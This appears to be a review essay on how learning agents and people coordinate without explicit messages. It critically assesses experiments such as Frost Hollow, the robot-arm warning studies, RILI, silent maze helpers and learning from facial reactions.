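| | Hand-designed signal | Pavlovian signalling | Fully learned communication |
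|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal is about | Designer chooses | Designer chooses | The pair learns |
| When the event is likely | Designer works it out | Co-agent learns | The pair learns |
| When to send | Designer chooses | Designer sets a threshold on the prediction | Sender learns |
| How to respond | Receiver learns, or follows instructions | Receiver learns, or follows instructions | Receiver learns |

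The designer also picks the channel, the clock and the learning rate. For the version for a person, the designers kept the same learning method but raised the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 and the accumulation threshold from 2.05 to 10.

These decisions give the receiver a signal that soon becomes stable. When both parties learn to communicate at once, every change by one alters what the other has to learn. In the Frost Hollow, the co-agent learns only from the wind, so by the second episode the agent in the fixed condition receives a nearly constant signal. Butcher and colleagues suggest that this stability let the agent avoid the large amounts of time and data that fully learned communication needs. That is plausible, but they did not run a fully learned pair on the same task, so it is unknown how much time and data this saved.

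### Does it lead to richer communication?

Butcher and colleagues call Pavlovian signalling a "natural bridge" to communication that both parties learn. This idea builds on communicative capital, the resources for communicating that a person and a machine develop together. Pilarski and colleagues, in their earlier article on prosthetic arms, count learned predictions as one form of it. Building communicative capital takes effort at first, as when two people interrupt a conversation to define a term that will save them time later. It can grow only if at least one of the two adapts.

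Their most striking example comes from patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had separated to treat epilepsy. Experimenters showed a number to the right hemisphere only, and the patient had to say it aloud, which requires the left. After a while, some patients managed this by nodding that many times so the left hemisphere could count the nods, though they were apparently unaware of the trick.

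Pilarski and colleagues imagine a person and a prosthesis building up capital in stages. At first the person can only signal approval or disapproval. The prosthesis then learns which facial expressions and tones of voice go with approval, and the person can use these to teach it simple commands. Later the two can develop shorthand for longer instructions.

Every stage of that progression relies on signals from the person to the machine, but the Frost Hollow co-agent receives none. It adapts, but it has no goal and no model of its partner. When a token was useless, as in the easy version of the task, the co-agent had no way to learn to stop sending it. Apart from the co-agent's forecast of the wind, any capital the pair builds up belongs to the receiver. Butcher and colleagues point out that a designer could give the co-agent information about its partner, and they cite an earlier study with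 a person in which the machine learned when to send its tokens. These additions would form much of the bridge, but the machine experiments did not include them.

Evidence on larger vocabularies is limited. Pilarski and colleagues replaced the single token with sets of three and five. The agents seemed to learn more slowly but end up with more reward, though the researchers call this result anecdotal. Extra tokens for the same prediction can indicate more exactly when the gust will come, but they don't convey information about anything else.

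To send cues about a new subject, a co-agent would need a new GVF question. Butcher and colleagues argue that a co-agent could create its own tokens, because a token's meaning for the sender depends only on the cumulant, the discount, the policy and the threshold. In their experiments, the designers chose all four. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) reports that agents can generate their own GVF questions by adjusting each one based on how much it helps with their main task. But those questions improve the agent's own internal representation, and a co-agent would also need to measure which predictions are worth sending to its partner. The partner's reward is an obvious candidate for that measure, but the Frost Hollow co-agent never sees it.

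A more immediate problem arises once the partner acts on the warnings, because many useful warnings prevent the event they predict. The Frost Hollow co-agent doesn't have this problem. The wind blows whether or not anyone takes shelter, so the co-agent can always check its prediction. Parker, Dawson and Pilarski (2023) studied the problem in *Continually Learned Pavlovian Signalling Without Forgetting for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Control*, using a robot arm that swung from side to side in a walled space and had to turn back before touching the sides. The co-agent predicted contact, and its token made the arm back off and reverse. Each successful warning left no contact to learn from, so the prediction shrank until it fell below the threshold and the arm hit the wall again.

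In a sense the co-agent was learning correctly. Its GVF predicted what would happen under the arm's current behaviour, and an arm that responds to every warning does not touch the wall. As the prediction became more accurate, it became less useful as a warning. An earlier study avoided this problem by stopping the learning before the trial began, but that gives up the main advantage of the method.

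Parker and colleagues tested off-policy learning, a remedy researchers had expected to work. In off-policy learning, a program learns about one way of behaving while it follows another. Here, the co-agent kept separate predictions for moving left and right. Over five automated trials of 50 back-and-forth motions, the arm still made frequent contact, more often than with ordinary TD(λ) at a λ of 0.9.

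A simpler change worked better. The co-agent still learned at the arm's current position, but it based the token on its prediction for a position further ahead. The arm usually turned back before reaching that position, so the prediction for that position did not fade. Looking one position ahead still allowed occasional contacts because the arm's stopping point drifted. Looking two positions ahead prevented these contacts. The designers also had to choose this distance, and they had to increase it when a person, who reacted more slowly, took over the controls.

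## What happened when people worked with prediction-learning agents?

People can begin to use a learned warning within minutes, whereas the machine agents in the Frost Hollow needed hundreds of episodes. But the evidence is thin. Four experiments by overlapping teams at the University of Alberta and DeepMind had at most eight participants in total. In each of the two virtual-reality experiments, the only participant was a team member.

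### Foraging in the dark

The earlier virtual-reality experiment, reported in *Learned human-agent decision-making, communication and joint action in a virtual reality environment* (Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues, 2019), had one participant, a co-author, who did three 180-second trials in each of three conditions. The participant was on a platform with six coloured balls, called fruit, around its edge. Each fruit changed colour as it ripened, and its point value rose and fell, sometimes below zero. All the fruit in a trial ripened in the same way, but the link between colour and points changed from trial to trial, so the participant had to relearn it each time. Touching a fruit with the right-hand controller harvested it for its current value.

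At regular intervals the scene went dark for about 20 seconds, and the participant could see the shapes of the fruit but not their colours. The machine partner, or copilot, still received the colours. It had to learn what they were worth, and it learned only from fruit that the participant touched with the left-hand controller. That touch removed the fruit without scoring, so the participant gave up a possible harvest each time. The environment supplied the value of the fruit, so the participant chose which fruit the copilot learned from but did not need to know what it was worth.

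The first condition had no copilot. In the second, the copilot played a sound whenever it predicted that a fruit was worth more than zero. Each of the six fruit had its own sound, so the participant also had to learn which sound went with which place. This is Pavlovian signalling with a threshold of zero, although the copilot estimated a colour's current value rather than forecasting a future event.

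In the third condition, the copilot learned from reward whether to play the sound. It used a contextual bandit, a method that makes a single choice in a given context, here the fruit's predicted value, and learns from the reward that follows. When the participant harvested the fruit after a sound, the copilot became more likely to play the sound at that predicted value if the harvest gained points, and less likely if it lost points.

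The reward-trained copilot could therefore adjust to its partner's speed. Suppose a fruit will be worth harvesting for another three seconds. A person who reaches it in two seconds benefits from the sound, while a person who takes five seconds loses points. With the slower person, the copilot will learn not to make the sound at that predicted value. But it would learn the same thing if its estimate of the fruit had been wrong, and it cannot distinguish the two cases because it keeps only one probability for each predicted value.

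The participant foraged more in the dark with either copilot than without one. Learning to interpret the sounds also seemed to cause several mistakes, in which the participant lost points by harvesting fruit. These happened mostly in the dark and at the less familiar locations. Pilarski and colleagues still see promise in the reward-trained copilot, partly because of the participant's score with it when every harvest that lost points was excluded. But excluding losses favours whichever condition prompted the most harvesting, even if the extra harvests were guesses, because someone who harvests more often will usually have more gains as well as more losses.

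The participant also played the conditions in a fixed order, with the reward-trained copilot last, after 18 minutes of play in the other two. Practice might explain some of the extra foraging, and tiredness might explain some of the mistakes. Nine minutes per condition from one person suggests that a copilot's sounds can change what someone attempts, but it can't establish that they raise the score. Pilarski and colleagues conclude that introducing cues gradually, as the reward-trained copilot did, is probably better than playing every cue from the start.

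### Ninety trials in the Frost Hollow

The Frost Hollow pilot also had one participant, a 40-year-old man on the study team, but it collected far more data. He did ten sessions over a month, each with nine five-minute trials. Brenneis and colleagues combined three kinds of gust timing (fixed, drifting and random) with three co-agent conditions. The participant worked alone, with an exact but slow co-agent that used the bit cascade as its clock, or with a fast but less exact one that used the tile-coded trace.

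He needed about 27 seconds on the warm spot to fill his heat gauge, then raised a controller above his head to bank a point. Wind gusts came roughly every 20 seconds and lasted four seconds, and a fifth of a second in the wind emptied the gauge. As in the machine version, he had to carry some heat through a gust to earn a point. In their longer account of the experiment, Pilarski and colleagues add that he could see the gauge only when it was at least nine-tenths full. They also played birdsong and wind noises at irregular times to disrupt his counting.

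He did not know which timing or which co-agent he had, and he saw none of the data until his colleagues had analysed it. He could of course tell when there was no co-agent. The significant differences were these:

| Timing of gusts | Points | Time in the wind | Time on the warm spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | Less with either co-agent than without one | None |
| Drifting | None | None | Less with the fast co-agent than with the exact one |
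| Random | None | Less with the fast co-agent than with the exact one or none | Less with the fast co-agent than with the exact one |

Neither co-agent significantly raised his score under any timing. Fixed timing came closest, with slightly higher scores with either co-agent (p = 0.08 for the comparison of all three kinds of help). One reason may be that he could count, so he never depended on the vibration. Machine agents had no memory and earned nothing without a co-agent. The score is also a coarse measure. A five-minute trial has about 240 seconds of still air, enough for at most nine points, so a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed in ten trials per combination.

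When the timing was random, he spent less time in the wind with the fast co-agent than with the exact one, but he also spent less time gathering heat. The fast co-agent seems to have made him more cautious, and the lost time gathering heat roughly offset the benefit of less time in the wind.

The benefit under fixed timing is harder to attribute to the co-agents' learning, because a timer set to the right interval might have kept the participant out of the wind just as well, and the experiment didn't test one. When the timing of the gusts drifted, a timer would fail and continual learning should help, but neither co-agent significantly reduced his time in the wind. The statistical tests also compare ten sessions by the same man, so they indicate how consistent he was but not how other people would perform.

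### Early reliability and trust

The two co-agents differed most at the start of a trial. Brenneis and colleagues counted a warning as useful if it came at least 0.89 seconds before the gust, about the time he needed to walk clear. With fixed timing, a trial had about 14 gusts. The exact co-agent was little help for nearly half of them, while the fast one was reliable after two.

His movements fit this difference. He nearly always waited for the fast co-agent's vibration before leaving the warm spot, and with fixed timing he seemed to be doing so by the second or third gust. With the exact co-agent and fixed timing, he used his own count to decide when to leave.

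But the timing alone does not prove that he relied on the vibration, as Brenneis and colleagues acknowledge. If he ignored it and always left two seconds before he expected the wind, he would move after a warning that came four seconds ahead but before one that came one second ahead. He would then appear to trust the first co-agent and distrust the second. The fast co-agent did give more notice than he needed, so his own timing could explain part of the pattern.

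The notes he wrote after each session are better evidence that he used the warnings. He wrote that he came to trust the co-agent quickly "when it learned fast", and that he could then let his mind wander. In some trials he stopped counting without deciding to. He would realise in a slight panic that he had lost count, then feel the vibration and move in time. Counting was tiring, and he suspected that he sometimes began relying on the co-agent too early. Pilarski and colleagues therefore leave open whether he stopped counting because he trusted the co-agent, or trusted it too soon because he wanted to stop counting.

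In one trial with random gusts, the exact co-agent gave its first useful warning at the fourth gust. It then did not warn reliably for five of the next six gusts, and the wind caught the participant several times. By the eleventh gust, he had gone back to his own count and was leaving early, which kept him safe but gave him less time on the warm spot.

He also used the vibration in two ways the designers had not planned. When it came too late to act on, he used it as a "checksum" to test whether his own count was keeping time. This may explain why the exact co-agent kept him out of the wind in the fixed condition even though he usually moved before it signalled. At other times, he felt the warning but risked staying because his gauge was almost full. He banked a point between a warning and a gust 14 times, 13 of them with the fast co-agent. That could be a sign of trust, but the fast co-agent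 also gave him more time to bank a point.

A newcomer might not do any of this. He could check a count against the vibration only because he was an expert who knew how the co-agent kept time. Brenneis and colleagues think this use is probably limited to people who know such agents well. He also wrote his notes once per session, after trials with both co-agents, so it is unclear which one most of his remarks refer to.

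Brenneis and colleagues suggest that early reliability matters more for trust than eventual accuracy does. The hypothesis is sensible, but the fast co-agent gave longer notice as well as earlier help, and either could have led the participant to trust it. The experiment did not measure trust directly. They propose adding a co-agent that is fully trained in advance, and offering participants an optional second task that would be hard to do while still counting.

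The preference for the fast co-agent may also depend on the resets. Machine agents did at least as well with the bit cascade, but they had 5,000 episodes to make up for a slow start. Every five minutes, the man in the Frost Hollow began again with a co-agent that had learned nothing. If his partner had kept what it learned, he would have sat through the slow start only once, and accuracy might have mattered more.

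### When heeding a warning erases it

Five able-bodied people took part in the first robot-arm study, the only one of the four experiments with more than one participant. In *Exploring the Impact of Machine-Learned Predictions on Feedback from an Artificial Limb* (Parker, Edwards and Pilarski, 2019), each participant used a joystick to steer an arm from side to side in a box, and had to bring it close to the walls without pressing hard against them. *Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication* (Parker, Edwards and Pilarski, 2014) had already reported preliminary findings from this work, so the two papers don't count as separate evidence.

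Each person did four five-minute tasks. In the first, they practised by pushing the arm into the walls on purpose. Meanwhile, a program learned to predict the electrical load on the shoulder motor over roughly the next 0.6 seconds from the arm's position and direction. For the other three tasks, they wore a blindfold and listened to music. They first had no feedback, then a vibration on the shoulder when the load was already high, and finally a vibration when the program predicted a high load.

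The predictive vibration lowered the average load significantly compared with the reactive vibration (p = 0.038) and with no feedback (p = 0.031). The reactive vibration, which started when the arm was already pressing on the wall, brought no significant improvement over no feedback.

Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so they had the most practice by the time they reached the predictive vibration. Practice could still be the explanation with only five people, though it counts somewhat against this that five extra minutes of practice made no significant difference between the second task and the third. The box also stayed in place, so a designer could have set a warning at the right distance from each wall by measuring, which the learning made unnecessary.

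Parker and colleagues suggest that the participants needed little training because people have learned from mobile phones to treat a buzz as a prompt to act. If so, part of the vibration's meaning came from an existing convention. The participants had also felt the same vibration during practice, when it meant that the arm was pressing too hard on the wall, so they only had to learn that it now came earlier.

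Parker and colleagues stopped the program's learning after the practice task, both to keep the comparison clean and because they knew that successful warnings would make the predictions fade. In a simplified example, the program learns at a rate of 0.1 and sends its warning when its prediction is above 400. The prediction at the point where the arm turns back starts at 600. When the arm turns, no contact follows, and the prediction for the next moment is close to zero because the arm is now moving away from the wall. Each successful turn then cuts the old prediction by a tenth, from 600 to 540, 486, 437 and 394, so the warning stops after four successful turns.

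The arm then goes a little further, to a position where the prediction from an earlier contact is still high. The warning comes there instead, and the same thing happens again. In the automated runs of Parker and colleagues' later study, the arm crept outward in this way, one position at a time, until it hit the wall and the prediction jumped back up.

Off-policy learning did not prevent this. Parker and colleagues attributed much of the problem to a shortage of data, since the agent updated its predictions for each direction only while the arm was moving that way. They never tried this approach with a person because they assumed a person's less regular movements would make the problem worse.

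In the later study, one participant did three trials of 50 back-and-forth motions with each of three methods. They faced away from the arm, wore headphones playing white noise, and learned of a contact or a predicted contact only from a sound. The program started each trial with no predictions and kept learning throughout.

With ordinary learning, the participant touched the walls repeatedly during the trials. Basing the warning on a position two steps ahead of the arm had been enough for the automated arm, but the participant still touched the walls too often. At four steps ahead, the participant touched a wall only once after the first motions, in one of the three trials. This happened during an unbroken sweep towards the wall. The sound started slightly late and the participant took time to react, so a fast sweep could reach the wall before the participant responded.

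Parker and colleagues defend testing a single person by arguing that a method meant to adapt to each user should work for any user, so one failure is informative. That argument is fair for ordinary learning and the two-step version, which both failed for this person. It does not justify testing the four-step version on only one person, because that version worked for this person but could still fail for most others. A slower person might need five steps, and Parker and colleagues expect the right number to vary.

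A warning that never fades also becomes a problem if someone moves the wall outward, because a person who obeys every warning will never discover the extra room, and the program will never learn about it. Parker and colleagues want the program to be able to forget a warning when the person ignores it and no contact follows. The program can then stay up to date only if the person sometimes ignores its warnings. This conflicts with the aim of earning the person's trust, because the more someone relies on the warnings, the less often they will test them.

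### Who was learning about whom?

The experiments differ in how far the person's behaviour could affect what the agent learned.

| Experiment | Participants | What the person's behaviour could change in the agent | Did the agent learn while the person relied on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, fixed cues | 1, a co-author | Which colours it learned about | Yes |
| Foraging, reward-trained cues | The same person | Which colours it learned about and when it played a sound | Yes |
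| Frost Hollow | 1, from the study team | Nothing | Yes |
| Robot arm, 2019 | 5 | Which positions and loads it learned from | No |
| Robot arm, 2023 | 1 | Which positions it learned from and whether its warnings lasted | Yes |

In the Frost Hollow, the man learned a good deal about the co-agent, such as how early its warning came and when to doubt it. The co-agent learned only about the wind, and its predictions ran in the background during the trials in which he had no co-agent. It made no predictions about him, so the two had no convention in Lewis's sense. He formed a habit around a dependable signal.

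The robot arm's program depended on its user, but it predicted contact with a wall or the load that contact caused. When its predictions faded, it had learned an effect of the person's caution without representing the person. The reward-trained copilot came closest to learning about a partner, but it could learn only whether harvesting after a sound tended to bring a reward.

None of these agents inferred what the person meant to do from a glance, a hesitation or a change of pace, so their results are not evidence that prediction learners can read social cues. Pilarski and colleagues propose using such signals in a later copilot, including head position, gaze and the hesitation of someone about to pick the wrong fruit.

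People who are new to the task would have to learn the task and the agent at the same time. Brenneis and colleagues expect this to affect trust but do not predict in which direction. *Learning to Partner*, Parker's 2024 doctoral thesis, describes an experiment in which two groups of people, rather than a single expert, used a simulated prosthesis. One group received direct feedback and the other predictive feedback, and both handled cups of different stiffness with and without a warning. The measurements included when participants' eyes reached and left a target relative to the movement of the hand. Parker concludes that signals that adapt during use "could be the key" to engaging people more deeply with a device. Deeper engagement might improve coordination over months of use, but it is a different outcome from fewer collisions or more points.

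## Can an agent work out what a person intends and what the task requires from behaviour?

People's movements often show what they are after. An agent can make use of this if it has some idea of how people with different goals behave. The calculation is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal was before the agent saw anything, and P(actions | goal) is how likely a person with that goal would be to act this way. The agent multiplies the two for every goal on its list, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

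Suppose a person on a grid is walking to either a lemon, four squares east and two north, or a plum, four squares east and two south. Both are equally likely at first. Assume that at each step, the person has a 45% chance of moving in each of the two directions that bring them closer to their goal, and a 5% chance of moving in each of the other two.

| Step | Probability if the goal is the lemon | Probability if the goal is the plum | Probability of the lemon afterwards |
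|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% |
| East | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% |
| East | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% |
| North | 0.45 | 0.05 | 90% |
| North | 0.45 | 0.05 | 99% |

The person's first three steps lead towards both fruits, so the agent cannot work out from them which one the person wants, however good its method.

Repeated interaction can improve the agent's estimates of both terms on the right of the formula. If this person usually goes for the plum, the agent might start with a 20% probability that the goal is the lemon, and the first step north would then raise it only to 69%. The agent can also learn which routes this person tends to take. If they always cover the north–south distance first, their first step would reveal the goal.

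But the agent can't use the rule to infer a goal that is missing from its list. If the person is walking to a window due east, the agent will keep giving each fruit a probability of 50%.

### Practising with a partner who knows the task

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) let an agent learn how behaviour depends on the goal by practising with a partner who knew the task, instead of specifying this by hand. The agent and its partner were both neural networks, moving around a five-by-five grid with ten objects of two kinds. Each game lasted ten steps. Both gained a point whenever either picked up the right kind of object and lost a point for the wrong kind. Only the partner, called the principal, could see which kind was right. The agent, called the assistant, had to work it out with no message channel between them.

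Each network estimated the future reward of every possible move from its observations and a memory of the game so far. After training, the pair averaged 4.6 points per game. A principal trained to play alone averaged 4.0, and a pair whose assistant could also see the target averaged 4.9. An assistant without a memory never picked up an object.

Woodward and colleagues then deducted 0.4 points for each move the principal made. The assistant now earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. In one recorded game, the principal moved once and the assistant collected all the right objects. In another, the principal stood still, and the assistant identified the target from that. This works only if the principal would have moved for the other target, so the two networks had developed their own simple code.

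The assistant also learned to seek information. When each partner could see only one square around itself, the assistant walked with the principal until a move revealed the target, then went off alone to collect objects. In another version, on a small L-shaped grid with one object, the assistant knew the target in half of the games, and the principal could not tell which ones. When the assistant did not know the target, it stepped into the principal's view. The principal then moved until it saw the object, and took one more step towards it only if it was worth collecting. Woodward and colleagues describe this as asking and answering a question. The pair learned this exchange without being programmed to do it, but they had practised all eight possible games.

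Ten people unfamiliar with the research then played as the principal in a version of the game with lemons and plums. Each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it, a significant difference. Two networks playing together averaged 4.6.

In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. People averaged 4.7 points in the other games, which implies that they averaged about half a point in the failed ones, far less than people scored alone. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the assistants coordinated with people as well as with networks once they had the right goal. But they seem to have excluded failed games only from the results with people, which makes the comparison too favourable to those results.

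The assistant could infer a goal within ten steps, but its memory was erased at the start of every game, so it could not use what it had learned about a person in earlier games. Some of what it had learned in training also suited only its training partner. In the version with the narrow view, pairs tended to open every game by moving in the same direction, and that direction differed between training runs. A person has no way of knowing about such a habit. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with a population of partners to discourage it.

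### Detours as signals in a silent maze game

In the board game Gnomes at Night, two players move one token through a maze towards a treasure. Each player has a different set of walls, so one can sometimes move the token where the other can't. *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which the players can't talk, whereas earlier work had let them. The seeker knows where the treasure is and may take several steps per turn. The helper takes one step per turn and has to work out which way the seeker wants the token to go.

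The helper assumes that a seeker with nothing to signal takes the shortest route. Suppose the seeker moves right, left, right and right again. The token ends up two squares to the right, which needed only two moves, so the step there and back may be a signal. At each turn, the helper does the following:

1. It finds the shortest route between the token's old and new positions, using only squares that the token visited.
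2. It removes that route from the seeker's moves and keeps the leftover pieces.
3. It checks each piece against four recognisers, one each for right, up, left and down.
4. It moves in the direction whose recogniser accepts the most pieces, ignoring directions that its own walls block.

Each recogniser is a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of moves one at a time, then accepts or rejects it. The helper learns the four automata with L*, a procedure based on yes-or-no questions. The helper guesses a direction and moves that way, and the seeker replies whether it wanted that move. After a yes, the leftover pieces count as examples of that direction and as counterexamples for the other three.

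The training data were 100 sequences of play from ten small mazes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues then tested the helper on new mazes, with 50 combinations of layout and treasure position for each size and 100 trials of each combination. They compared it with a helper that guessed at random and with one that the seeker told directly which move to make. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report these success rates:

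| | 9 × 9 mazes | 12 × 12 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Helper guesses | 28.6% | 17.7% |
| Helper interprets movements | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| Seeker tells the helper | 94.1% | 98.0% |

The two lower rows do not differ significantly. But in the larger mazes, the helper that relied on movements failed in 9.5% of trials, nearly five times as often as the one that received messages. It also needed significantly more steps, because every signal uses up moves.

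All the seekers were programs that planned routes with a standard path-finding algorithm and inserted signalling moves according to a fixed scheme. The experiment therefore shows that a helper can learn an unknown code made of movements if its partner uses the code consistently and, during training, gives overt yes-or-no answers. A human seeker might also take a detour because they were lost or had changed their mind, and the helper would treat that detour as a request.

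Misreadings also affected the seeker's picture of the maze. When the helper did not make the expected move, the seeker assumed that a wall was in the way and remembered it. In the larger mazes, a seeker with a guessing helper remembered about 40 walls, of which 44% were wrong. With the helper that interpreted movements, it remembered about 12, of which 17% were wrong. A person might similarly conclude that a robot cannot do something when it has only misunderstood them.

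### Partners who change from one round to the next

Woodward's assistants and the silent helper both treated each game separately. Parekh and Losey (2023), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, built an agent that learns across interactions and expects its partner to change between them. In their main example, a person and a robot arm repeatedly pick one of five coloured blocks each, and the robot gets a higher reward the closer its block is to the person's.

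The agent represents what the person is doing in one round by a short list of numbers, z, called the strategy. A second list, p, represents how the strategy changes between rounds:

zᵢ₊₁ = f_p(zᵢ, τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the robot's record of its own positions, movements and rewards in round i. Someone who copies the robot's last block has a different p from someone who avoids it.

The robot learns z without labelled examples, using two neural networks. One turns the record of a round into z, and the other is trained to reconstruct the robot's rewards from z and the robot's path. The reconstruction is accurate only if z captures whatever the person did that affected the rewards. Other networks estimate p from the last few strategies and predict the next strategy. The robot then learns by trial and error which actions earn the most over many rounds, given the prediction and how uncertain it is. It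 can therefore learn to influence the person. For example, if a nearby block is easier to reach, the robot earns more by acting in ways that lead the person to choose that block.

Parekh and Losey emphasise that the robot never observes the person's choice, but it can work out the choice from its reward and its own position, because the reward depends on the distance to the person's block. Whoever calculates the reward must know which block the person picked, so a robot in a workshop would need some other way to find out what the person chose.

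Parekh and Losey compared their method, RILI, with an earlier one, LILI, which assumes that everybody reacts to the robot by the same rule. In their first study, 22 people played an on-screen game of tag against both. The person chose a hiding place on a circle and the agent tried to reach it. Each agent started with no experience and kept learning from one player to the next, for 15,000 rounds in total, or about 680 per person. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI, where a catch meant ending within half a radius of the hiding place. Near the end, people playing against RILI also hid more often in the half of the circle closer to where the agent started, so it was probably influencing them. But players of tag want to be unpredictable, so catching them is evidence that an agent can predict people rather than coordinate with them.

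The second study used the blocks and had 11 participants, all men. The robot had practised for 10,000 rounds with three kinds of simulated person: one who copied it, one who avoided its last choice, and one who ignored it and worked through the blocks in order. Participants then did 30 rounds with each method. RILI matched the person's block more often for 10 of the 11 participants, a split that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. Parekh and Losey's significance tests give much stronger results, but the values they report are too large to come from 11 or 22 pairs of scores. Parekh and Losey presumably treated rounds from the same person as independent.

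LILI reached for the middle block in 87% of rounds, though people chose it in only a third. The middle is the best guess for a robot that can't predict the next block, because it is 1.2 places away from the person's block on average, while an end block is 2 places away. RILI chose the middle about as often as people did, which means that it acted on predictions instead of defaulting to the middle.

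Participants were told to pick a pattern, stick to it and avoid choosing at random. This suits a method that looks for patterns, and people in ordinary work may be less orderly. Only one participant did worse with RILI than with LILI. He had used a familiar pattern with LILI, but with RILI he worked inwards from the two ends, which the simulated people never did.

An agent that learns across rounds should also remember earlier partners. In a simulated version of tag, RILI played with about 300 partners that followed different rules, then played with the first five again with its learning switched off. It still did nearly as well as an agent that knew where each partner was hiding. Its performance dropped at first when partners followed four rules that people had suggested in an online survey and that differed from anything in its training. It recovered over 1,000 further rounds, which is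 a long time for a human partner.

Parekh and Losey also derive a limit on how much worse the agent can do with new partners from the same population. On a scale where the cost of a round runs from 0 to 1, the average cost with new partners will, with 95% confidence, exceed the average over the N partners already met by no more than

√((K + ln(2√N / 0.05)) / 2N)

where K measures how far learning has moved the agent from its starting assumptions. With 20 partners, this margin is at least 0.36 even when K is 0. That is a loose guarantee for an agent that has met only a few people, and it says nothing about a person from outside the population.

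### Norms learned from strangers

An agent can also learn what people in general expect of each other, so that it is easier to work with from the start. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, tried this with a mixed-motive game, like Chicken, in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points, loses some for every moment spent speeding up or slowing down, and gains 50 for crossing first. A collision leaves the pedestrian with −150 and the car with −100.

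Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 rounds between 96 people and compared the rounds with high joint scores with the rest. They identified three norms:

- **Outcome predictability.** It becomes clear early on who will go first. The measure is the entropy of the predicted outcome, the same kind of quantity that the stick-carrying robot tried to reduce.
- **Value alignment.** One player claims priority and the other yields. Yang and colleagues give each player an angle from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism, and in good rounds the two angles add up to about 90°.
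- **Advantage awareness.** The player who starts closer or faster tends to go first, and otherwise the car does, since it has less to lose in a crash.

The third norm lets two identical players use a difference in starting position to take different roles, which they would otherwise have no way to do. When Yang and colleagues paired copies of the same agent, the copies scored lower without this norm.

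The researchers wrote the norms into the instructions for several large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the researchers trained a small network to reproduce the decisions of one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Twenty-four new participants then played 72 rounds each, divided equally among four versions of the agent. They were not told that they were playing against AI.

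The joint score with the norms was nearly four times the score with instructions that only described the game, but that baseline was weak. The score with the norms was only 12% higher than with instructions that put avoiding a crash ahead of going first. It was also 43% higher than the score for pairs of people, but that figure came from the earlier 96 participants, so different people produced the two scores.

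Agents trained to imitate the recorded players did worse than the agent with the norms. Those trained only on the best rounds did worse than those trained on all of them, perhaps because the best rounds included no examples of players recovering from a bad start. It therefore helped that the researchers had worked out what made the good rounds good, but this also means that the agent did not discover the norms itself.

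The study was not designed to test learning about a partner. Yang and colleagues mixed the pairs and hid players' identities to keep them from adapting to each other, and the final network received only the last second of movement as input. Because a norm describes what people generally do, it is useful with a stranger but cannot capture what is particular to a familiar partner.

### Reactions that people did not mean as feedback

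Movements show where a person is going, but a frown might show that the agent has misunderstood the task. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded the faces of 17 people watching a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on its score. They knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but nobody asked them to teach the taxi.

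Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves, watching the facial reactions with the objects disguised and ranking the three kinds of object by value. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, or about 1.8 of the three pairs in the right order, compared with 1.5 by guessing. The best scored 0.57 and was the only one to beat chance significantly after a correction for multiple tests. The facial reactions contained information about what the task rewarded, but most of the six could hardly use it.

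Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the reward from facial movements and head motion. They report that it could rank the events from recorded reactions, improve the taxi's behaviour from live ones, and evaluate a robot sorting cans. The network did not receive the state of the task, which allowed them to move it from the taxi task to can sorting but also left it without information about what a person was smiling at.

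Written reactions are easier to interpret. In Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, people described abstract shapes to a language model, which had to select the right three to five out of ten. They used ordinary language, so this is not coordination without overt communication. But the model also learned from their replies to its selections, which they did not intend as training. After each round of games, an unmodified copy of the model reread the conversations and judged whether each reply was positive or negative. The researchers then retrained the model on the selections that received positive replies. Over six rounds of about 330 games each, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%.

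This works because when a person types "no, not that one", a reader can tell that a mistake was made without knowing which shape the person meant. However, the model improved at the task by learning from many users' pooled games, not by learning about any individual user.

### Do these agents pick up social cues?

Researchers can use "learning from cues" to describe two different achievements. The agent may have found out for itself which features of behaviour matter, or a designer may have told it which features matter and left it to learn only what they mean.

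| Agent | What its designers chose | What it had to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Woodward and colleagues' assistant | Two possible targets and the rewards | Which movements, or lack of movement, reveal the target |
| Silent helper in the maze | That detours carry the signal | Which detour means which direction |
| RILI | A reward that depends on the person's choice | Patterns in how the choice changes |
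| Agent with social norms | The three norms and how to measure them | How to apply them in each situation |
| Taxi watcher | Facial and head movements | Which movements go with which reward |
| Shape-selecting model | That replies show success or failure | Better selections |

Designers can give an agent a great deal of help in interpreting behaviour. Cui and colleagues identified seven useful gestures in their recordings, including smiles, nods and eye-rolls, and designed the network's inputs with these in mind. The instructions to the shape-selecting model listed "no", "undo", "good" and "yes" as typical signs. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) goes further and counts a chatbot's message as good if, for example, the user's next message is long enough. The paper calls such signals coarse proxies, and a long reply may be a complaint.

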